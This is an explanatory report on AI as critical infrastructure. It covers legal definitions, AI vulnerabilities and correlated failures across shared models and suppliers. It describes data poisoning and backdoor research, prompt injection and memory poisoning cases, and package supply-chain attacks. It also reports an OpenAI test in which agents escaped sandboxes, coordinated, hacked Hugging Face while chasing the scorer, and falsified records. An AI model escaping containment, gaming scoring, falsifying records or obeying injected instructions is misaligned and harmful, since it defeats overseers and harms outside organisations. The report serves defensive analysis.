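# AI as critical infrastructure: what a single AI vulnerability could do to national security and relations between states

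## What does it mean to treat AI as critical infrastructure?

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. Familiar examples include power grids, waterworks, telephone networks and payment systems. In the United States, private companies own much of this infrastructure, but a failure harms everyone who depends on it. That mismatch is the usual reason governments take an interest.

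AI is now used in many critical systems. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists many examples. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, banks have relied on it to catch fraud for over a decade, and energy companies are building it into grid maintenance. Because of uses like these, the group wants the President to designate AI as a critical sector in its own right. The phrase "AI as critical infrastructure" is loose, though, and can refer to the data centres and chips that AI runs on, to the models and the companies behind them, or to the AI inside a power grid that was critical long before AI arrived.

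### The American definition and the sector system

U.S. law (42 U.S.C. § 5195c) defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on its security, its economic security, its public health or safety, or any combination of these. Congress adopted this wording shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the definition classes a thing as critical because of what would happen if it stopped working. Since virtual assets count, an AI model could qualify in principle.

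A definition this broad needs a method for deciding what qualifies, and early attempts to apply it went badly. The Department of Homeland Security's national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and government inspectors found petting zoos and water parks among them.

For most purposes, federal agencies work with 16 sectors, which are groups of assets and networks that provide a common function. The Department of Homeland Security alone is responsible for eight (chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology and nuclear power) and shares responsibility for two more, government facilities and transport. The Energy Department covers energy, the Treasury finance, the Defense Department the defence industrial base, the Environmental Protection Agency water, and the health and agriculture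 departments health care and food.

An agency in this role is called a sector risk management agency. Its legal duties include assessing the sector's risks, sharing threat information, helping during incidents and serving as the sector's everyday contact in government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the overall effort.

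Designation as a critical infrastructure sector imposes fewer obligations than the word "designation" suggests. Partnerships between agencies and companies are mostly voluntary, and binding rules come from separate laws, some of which use the sector list. *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, September 2026) advised companies to work out whether they fall within one of the 16 sectors, because that will help determine who must report cyber incidents under a 2022 law.

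AI has no critical infrastructure sector of its own, but most AI companies fit the description of the information technology sector, which includes hardware makers, software developers and service providers.

The list can change. The Department of Homeland Security (2021), in a report to the President that CISA prepared, counted at least 12 changes to the federal idea of a critical sector since 1996. The same report set out how to judge a candidate. Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses the method into four tests:

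1. **Common function.** The candidate is a collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. **Debilitating effect.** Its disruption could do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. **Inadequate existing governance.** Current rules, policies and institutions do not fully deal with its risks.
4. **Benefit from coordination.** The sector needs, and would gain from, the kind of partnership that designation brings.

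CISA's original has five questions because it asks separately whether the assets form a logical collection and whether they serve a common function. Answering yes to all five should lead to a recommendation to designate, although the report describes the process as a deliberation and warns against treating it as a formula. Under the governance and coordination tests, something clearly vital can stay off the list if existing arrangements already manage its risks well enough. People disagree about whether AI passes all four tests.

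### From the chip to the user

Most current AI products rest on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data so that many different products can use them. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model responds to input. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. The original keeps working, so a theft need not interrupt anyone's service.

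Several layers, often run by different companies, separate a model's weights from the person using it. Suppose an engineer at a water utility asks a software vendor's AI maintenance assistant why a pump is overheating. The vendor's program adds its own instructions and some of the utility's manuals to the question, then sends it all to a foundation model through the model developer's interface. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which may belong to another company. The answer returns by the same route. The engineer may know the vendor's name but not which model the assistant uses or who owns the data centre.

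This arrangement is common, but some developers publish their models' weights, which would let the utility run a model on its own machines. The utility would then depend less on the developer from day to day, but it would have to install any repaired version itself.

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might read the pump's log, order a part and change a setting. This matters for safety because a person has to act on a mistaken answer before it has any effect, while an agent with the necessary permissions can act on its own mistake.

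On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents. The new term covers the same systems as the old one, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human beings. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the order does not change earlier regulations and contracts. Federal law still has its own definition of artificial intelligence. The order called for draft legislation within 60 days to define the new term, but only Congress could put such a definition into law.

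### Three things to protect

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Iran attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026. Iranian state media presented them as part of "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Careful training and well-guarded weights do not protect AI hardware from this kind of attack.

In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install alongside their other tools, and inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Fences, guards and backup generators at Amazon's data centres could not have prevented the attack. Perfectly secure model weights would not have prevented it either, because the attacker apparently tampered with the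 product around the model and left the model itself unchanged.

For AI inside existing infrastructure, the example has to be hypothetical. Newer methods of controlling a power grid depend on sensor readings, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an attacker could corrupt or interrupt them. A grid operator might then run a sound model in a well-defended data centre and still match supply to demand that does not exist. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares the stakes with those in banking. A model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cause a power cut.

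The three overlap in practice. Pendleton and colleagues stress that AI and the grid depend on each other, since AI helps to manage the grid and AI data centres need its electricity. A fault in one can therefore spread to the other. If a cluster of large data centres suddenly disconnects during a grid disturbance, the loss of demand can destabilise a whole region's power supply, even if every AI model is working properly.

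People disagree about the phrase partly because they apply it to different things. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as something that critical infrastructure produces. He calls the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications, "probably critical". Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a much broader definition, which covers model development, computing facilities, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. *Load-Bearing* is mainly about AI used in power, water and transport. Even if Andersen is right that data centres deserve protection first, his approach would leave no one specifically responsible for a hidden fault in a widely used model.

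### A flaw, an outage and a withdrawal

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in a model, or in the software, data or tools around it, that lets someone mislead, alter, disable or copy the system, or that lets the system act beyond its authority. It can go unnoticed for years while the system appears to work. The remedy is to find and repair it, whereas other kinds of AI failure can call for quite different responses.

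An outage, in which a service stops, can happen without an attacker. The Congressional Research Service describes a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The state's governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily shut their plants. The utility's own investigation found that the equipment had been properly maintained and that high winds had made a routine venting procedure dangerous. A search for software flaws would have found nothing, but backup capacity and a practised recovery plan help in an outage like this.

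In a withdrawal, the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, decides to stop providing something that still works. China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, are a hardware example. An AI company could do the same by ending a contract, closing its service to a country or retiring a model. Repairs and spare generators don't help when a supplier refuses to supply, so the customer needs contractual rights or another supplier.

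An attacker may use a vulnerability to cause an outage, or the developer may cause one itself by withdrawing the model until a serious vulnerability is fixed.

The American legal definition fits some of these cases better than others. "Incapacity or destruction" describes an outage well and, from the customer's side, a withdrawal fairly well. It fits a secretly altered model poorly, because such a model keeps running and mostly gives good answers, though a lawyer might reply that a system nobody can trust is incapacitated. CISA's separate list of 55 national critical functions, published in 2019, fits that case better. It covers functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating, and "corruption" is close to what happens when someone tampers with a model.

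### Britain and the European Union

Under British policy, an asset counts as critical national infrastructure if its "loss or compromise" could do major harm to essential services, or significantly affect national security, defence or the working of the state. The word "compromise" again covers a system that has been tampered with. In September 2024 the British government added data centres to the category, its first addition since 2015. The change covers the buildings but does not alter the status of AI developers. European Union law starts with essential services, meaning those crucial to vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Under a 2022 directive on critical entities, member states identify the organisations that provide these services and where an incident would cause significant disruption. A companion directive on cybersecurity extends to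 cloud providers and data centres. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. It therefore deals directly with AI inside existing infrastructure, which the American sector list does not single out.

### Does the 2024 memorandum still govern American policy?

The current American system is based on the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 April 2024. It replaced a 2013 directive and confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that it kept the same 16 sectors, although CISA had put forward space and the bioeconomy for consideration. NSM-22 also ordered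 a list of "systemically important entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. A large cloud or AI company might conceivably be listed even if AI never becomes a sector.

NSM-22 is probably still in force. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it within 180 days, with recommendations to revise, rescind or replace it, but the Congressional Research Service found no resulting policy available a year later. A 2026 memorandum on the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems cancelled two older directives, but ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* identifies these as National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, not NSM-22. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*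 (2026), released on 26 November, announces a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Orders from that effort could still affect NSM-22, so anyone relying on it would need to check them.

The arrangements for carrying out the memorandum have changed more than the memorandum itself. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in confidence, and with it an advisory board on AI safety and security. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported a proposed replacement for the framework in July 2026. CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular systems that an adversary would most want to hit, which Andersen calls the "crown jewels". If the agency carries this through, a place on the list of sectors may matter less than whether officials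 count a given data centre, network or control system as one of those systems.

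## What is an AI vulnerability, and how have such flaws been exploited?

An AI vulnerability can arise at almost any point in a system's life. An attacker might tamper with the training data, hide instructions in a document that the finished model reads, alter the software around the model, or copy the model itself. An AI agent can also do things its operator didn't authorise, even with no attacker involved. Developers can fix some of these flaws within hours, but for others they can only make an attack less likely to work.

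### Poisoned training data

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes documents meant to teach the model something its developer did not intend, hoping the developer will collect them. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who supply some training data. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

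*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents can compromise a small model or a much larger one. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1%, which would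 have made the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on more data.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, which the team chose because it is easy to measure. In a more worrying experiment, the team used fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, to make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests.

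A developer who doesn't know the trigger could therefore test the model at length and find nothing wrong. But the attacker has to commit first, which gives the developer a chance to filter the data before training and search the finished model for hidden behaviour afterwards. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, though slowly and unevenly. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents would be more reliable, but it is expensive, and the developer would have to find those documents first.

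Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training developers do before release, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging one kind of task, would take more poisoned documents. Their experiment makes poisoning look easier than researchers had thought, but it doesn't show that anyone could poison a finished commercial product this way.

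### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Prompt injection requires no access to a model's training. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate commands from content. An attacker can therefore put commands that the model may follow in content such as an email or a web page. If the system only writes summaries, it may produce a misleading one. If it is an agent with access to files or payments, the attacker gains a way to use that access.

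A well-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French news report from a security conference, quotes François Deruty of the security firm Sekoia, who thinks defences have adapted since then but the principle remains valid. Adrien Merveille of Check Point, another security firm, described a company that used AI agents to look for signs of attack in its security logs. Attackers placed an instruction in web traffic that the logs recorded, and when the agent read it, it stopped recording their activity until a later message told it to start again. This account is second-hand and comes from a firm that sells security products, so it deserves some caution.

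Developers usually harden an agent by running automated attack tools against it, collecting the attacks that work and retraining the agent to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which a larger collection of attacks did not give better protection. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks.

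Under the most successful of those attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, because the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. The sample was small, and the team had picked the tasks because simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The results still give buyers reason to ask how many distinct attacks are among the thousands a vendor claims to have tested against.

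The same team built a defence that rewards variety in the practice attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Under one attack, a rival tool that discards suspicious documents blocked slightly more, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16% of the time. An intelligence service or hospital that needed those documents might find the rival tool almost as disruptive as the attack.

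Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. If an attacker plants a false note, it could affect an answer weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. Security specialists call this memory poisoning. In ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says investigators may find no malware, stolen password or compromised account. He adds that researchers, rather than criminals, have done most of the demonstrations so far. An operator can delete a false note, but only after someone realises it is false.

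### Tampering with the software around a model

Few organisations write all the software that connects them to a model. Programmers download much of it as free packages from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker who gains control of a popular package can add code that runs on the computer of anyone who installs the altered version and steals the passwords and access keys stored there.

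LiteLLM, an open-source tool that passes requests to many different AI providers, suffered two such attacks in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the second to May, when the company behind the tool accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal systems. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of all the project's code repositories. LiteLLM (2026) has acknowledged that on 21 October its own release process built, signed and published a malicious version. That version would therefore have passed a check that it came from LiteLLM.

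The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security firm Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The full effects can take months to emerge. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock did not analyse an archive stolen in the first attack, in March, until August, when it linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains.

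A similar attack targeted Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that someone published two malicious versions of it on 17 November. The toolkit worked as usual while hidden code collected credentials. PyPI isolated the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that users downloaded them around 150 times.

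Detection was fast in both cases, partly because scanners can find malicious code. Publishing a clean version is also quick, but cleaning up afterwards takes longer because the attacker may have every credential on an affected machine. The malicious code in Microsoft's toolkit also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, and changing a password does not cancel tokens already issued. The security firm StepSecurity found no confirmation that any of those requests succeeded.

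Some harmful components contain no malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a company that sells security products, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. One category was "agent skills", packaged instructions that an agent follows to do a task. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related trick, and none ran code during installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss a skill whose harmful instructions are written in plain English.

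### Stealing or imitating a model

An attacker who steals a model's weights can practise attacks on the copy in private and train away its safeguards. The developer might notice the break-in or an unusually large transfer of data, but it cannot get the copy back.

Someone can imitate a model without a break-in by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute concerns people who use it on a competitor's model without permission.

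In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as saying that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had earlier attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI.

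Those figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a single business customer. A developer therefore has to look for coordination between accounts, and an imitator can use more than one developer's models. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the White House promised to help companies detect these campaigns and to encourage them to share information. Government Executive (2026) describes a separate June memorandum directing senior defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on protocols against theft, copying and compromise.

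The accusations come from a government and from companies with a commercial interest in stopping imitators. Kratsios himself conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Whether imitation exploits a flaw is also debatable, since the model is answering questions as its developer intended. Closing the accounts stops further extraction but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the answers. The harm to national security depends on what the imitator does with the copy.

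### Agents that exceed their authority

*Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a small incident at Meta in March 2026 that involved no attacker. An AI agent posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval. An employee followed the guidance and posted sensitive data, which stayed exposed for nearly two hours.

The most serious documented case began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran AI agents inside "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers with no general access to the internet, but the agents could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited flaws in this service to get online,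 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to attack the company.

Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

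The test itself explains much of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Earlier training had also reinforced cheating. Many agents had already worked out the correct answers by illegitimate means, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. In any case, the effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method.

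Early signs appeared in May, when an agent left its first message for other agents on the 12th and another gained unintended internet access on the 26th. An internal team saw some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant the activity was. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running that system on these tests. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the independent investigators' remit did not include checking its claims. Monitoring is also less useful if agents can alter the records it relies on, and the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated records,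 though only on a small scale.

OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven most of the activity, tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls that come with the public version of ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the original test probably overstates the risk to ordinary customers. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) nevertheless expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers also have to change how their models behave, and nobody can yet guarantee that such a change will hold in every situation.

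### How these flaws differ from ordinary bugs

In September 2026 LiteLLM had an ordinary software failure. A one-line change made records of failed requests pile up until a customer's servers ran out of memory and its service went down. Engineers traced the fault to that change and published a corrected version, a kind of repair programmers have practiced for decades.

A model's tendency to obey a hidden instruction comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can yet identify the ones responsible. With no faulty line of code to correct, the developer has to retrain the model or put controls around it. The prompt-injection experiment shows that retraining may block familiar attacks while leaving the model open to others. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw, so a customer who relies on the model needs to test it again.

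Testing is also harder because developers usually let a model choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. One safe answer is only weak evidence that the model will respond safely next time, and a dangerous answer may be hard to reproduce. Testers therefore need to measure a failure rate over many attempts, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. A defence that stops 99.5% of hostile messages still lets one in 200 through, and an attacker can keep sending them.

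A damaged model can also appear to work normally. Ordinary monitoring checks that a service is running and responding quickly, and a backdoored model would pass. If a model that sorts intelligence reports began to overlook one subject, its users might notice only by comparing its choices with those of a person or another model. Access controls can similarly miss a hijacked agent that does harm using valid credentials. Nguyen points out that these controls can confirm an agent's identity but were never built to verify that its actions match what its user wanted.

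Ordinary software can also fail quietly. In July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending. Every answer remained correct, so the higher spending was the main symptom. LiteLLM found the cause and released a fix within a week. Finding and removing the cause of a silent failure is usually much harder when that cause lies inside a model.

### What AI shares with other software

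Americans for Responsible Innovation lists supply-chain manipulation alongside data poisoning and distillation as attacks that exploit the ways AI differs from conventional software. The autumn cases mostly don't fit that description. At LiteLLM and Microsoft, someone gained the ability to publish an official package and added credential-stealing code to it, which attackers have long done with software unrelated to AI. The altered Amazon coding assistant of July 2025 was closer to a hybrid, because the attacker used an ordinary weakness to insert instructions for an AI system.

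Even the Hugging Face breach depended on conventional weaknesses. The agents found working credentials that people had left on the public internet and exploited previously unknown flaws in ordinary software. Their persistence and coordination were new, but a human intruder could have used the same weaknesses.

Much of the protection is therefore familiar. After the attack on Microsoft's toolkit, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advised organisations to install packages only from an internal store of approved versions, set credentials to expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. At LiteLLM, revoking one exposed key in May would have closed the route the attacker used in October.

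The same measures limit the damage from flaws inside a model. An agent that has fallen for a hidden instruction cannot send a confidential file if it has no permission to open it. This is why the specialists in Clubic's report, who think that no model is immune to prompt injection, want organisations to build their security around the AI. This approach has limits. OpenAI's sandbox was such a control, and its agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. An assistant that handles email also has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so removing either permission would make it much less useful.

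## How can one flaw affect many organisations at once?

A flaw in one model or package becomes a national problem when many organisations depend on it, often without knowing that they share it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several systems fail together. For example, contaminated fuel can stop both engines of an aircraft.

Organisations that share a flaw fail together only if something triggers it in each of them at about the same time and the flaw does harm before anyone repairs it.

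### Routes from one fault to many users

The most direct route is a foundation model that several products use. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model that tends to misread negative numbers in tables. A water utility's maintenance assistant, a hospital's record summariser and a ministry's budgeting tool all use that model through different vendors. Once the vendors switch to the new version, all three products start making the same mistake, and their users have no reason to tell one another about it. An outage at the developer would spread even faster, because it doesn't depend on a particular input. A backdoor would usually spread more slowly, since the attacker has to deliver the trigger to each system.

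Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a handful of companies build the foundation models everyone else uses, and that the models' training data overlap substantially. It cites a 2024 warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make correlated failures more likely.

Models bought from two developers may still share a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives three reasons why having different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent. Developers train on overlapping public text, derive some models from common bases, and test their models on the same benchmarks. A poisoned web page could therefore reach several companies' training data, and a fault that the usual benchmarks don't cover could pass every company's checks. Souly and colleagues did not test whether one set of poisoned documents would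 get through different companies' filters.

A model can also leave mistakes in software that stays in use long after the model is retired, and correcting the model does not fix the programs it has already written. GitHub has reported that its Copilot assistant writes 46% of its users' code on average, though Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that companies selling such tools have a reason to give high figures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors. If the same weakness recurs in thousands of programs, an attacker who learns to exploit it can look for it in all of them.

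Organisations that use different models can still be exposed to the same flaw if they share libraries or connectors (the software that links a model to data and tools). For example, when an attacker compromised the LiteLLM library, an organisation that had adopted several models as a precaution might have been running all of them through it.

Cloud services create a similar dependence. A cloud region is a group of data centres that one provider runs in one area, and competing AI companies may rent space in the same region. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted unrelated services, including the messaging app Signal and the AI search company Perplexity. Data centres in separate places can also fail together. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that traffic from scattered data centres passes through a small number of exchange points, where networks connect,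 and that fibre cables, power lines and roads often follow the same corridors. If a digger cuts a data centre's fibre, the centre can't serve users even if its backup generators work.

AI agents can also spread an attack between organisations that have no common supplier. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction telling it to include the same text in every order it sends. The agents at the manufacturer's suppliers read those orders and may copy the text into their own. Cohen and colleagues described such self-copying instructions in 2024. The spread stops at any agent that ignores the instruction, and at any step where a person checks what goes out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face passed material among themselves on a large scale, but they all belonged to one company's test, so the case is weak evidence of how far such material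 would spread between organisations.

### The arithmetic of failing together

An illustrative example shows how much a small shared component can matter. Imagine twenty organisations, each with a 5% chance of failing in any given year, so that on average one of them fails each year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is

P(10 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20,

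which comes to about 0.000000011. That is once in 88 million years.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each organisation's 5% annual risk comes from a component that all twenty use. About once in 100 years, that component fails and all twenty fail with it. The expected number of failures is still one a year. Each organisation still has a 5% chance of failing, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find no difference. But the chance that at least half of them fail in the same year is nearly 900,000 times higher.

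Sharing a system instead lowers the risk when a single failure is enough to do the damage. Suppose all twenty organisations hold a copy of the same secret plan, and any one system has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) if they use independent systems, but only 5% if they all keep the plan on one shared system.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that ten or more fail |
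|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent systems | 1 | 64% | 1 in 88 million |
| One percentage point of risk from a shared component | 1 | 57% | About 1 in 100 |
| One system shared by all | 1 | 5% | 1 in 20 |

A government should therefore worry about shared components if it mainly needs some of its agencies to keep working. If its main need is to protect a secret its agencies share, it may prefer a single well-guarded system, but if each agency also keeps its own secrets there, one leak exposes them all.

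The example assumes that sharing leaves each organisation's own risk at 5%. In practice, a large supplier may have much better security than twenty small organisations could afford, or it may attract more determined attackers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the risk from real AI systems comes from shared parts, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast the risk.

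### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The calculation for independent systems would be a fair guide to organisations using different models only if those models failed independently. The usual worry about monoculture came from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which started much of this research, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, the group can make worse decisions overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer. A second employer with its own imperfect ranking might have spotted a good applicant the first one missed.

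Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument to foundation models in 2022. They proposed that systems built from the same components are more likely to produce the same outcomes, so one person might be rejected everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes such blanket rejection more likely. They do accept that using several algorithms brings in more information, provided that the shared algorithm is only about as good as each alternative. If it is clearly better, the extra information may not be enough to justify using several.

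Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On a second public leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

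Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who had bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

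The same team simulated a job market in which twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Every employer was filling the same post, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to it, and the gap overstates how many people were unfairly excluded.

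Models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards, this time allowing for difficulty. Garg had worked on the 2025 measurements and Raghavan on the 2021 theory, so both were testing a narrative they had helped to create. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

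This correction has its own weakness, which the team demonstrated. The only way to judge a question's difficulty is to see how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the question looks hard and the blind spot disappears from the results. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared once other companies' models were added for comparison. They conclude that the smaller leaderboard can't settle whether a monoculture exists. On the larger one, some monoculture remains, because the models fall into groups that match who built them better than what they are good at.

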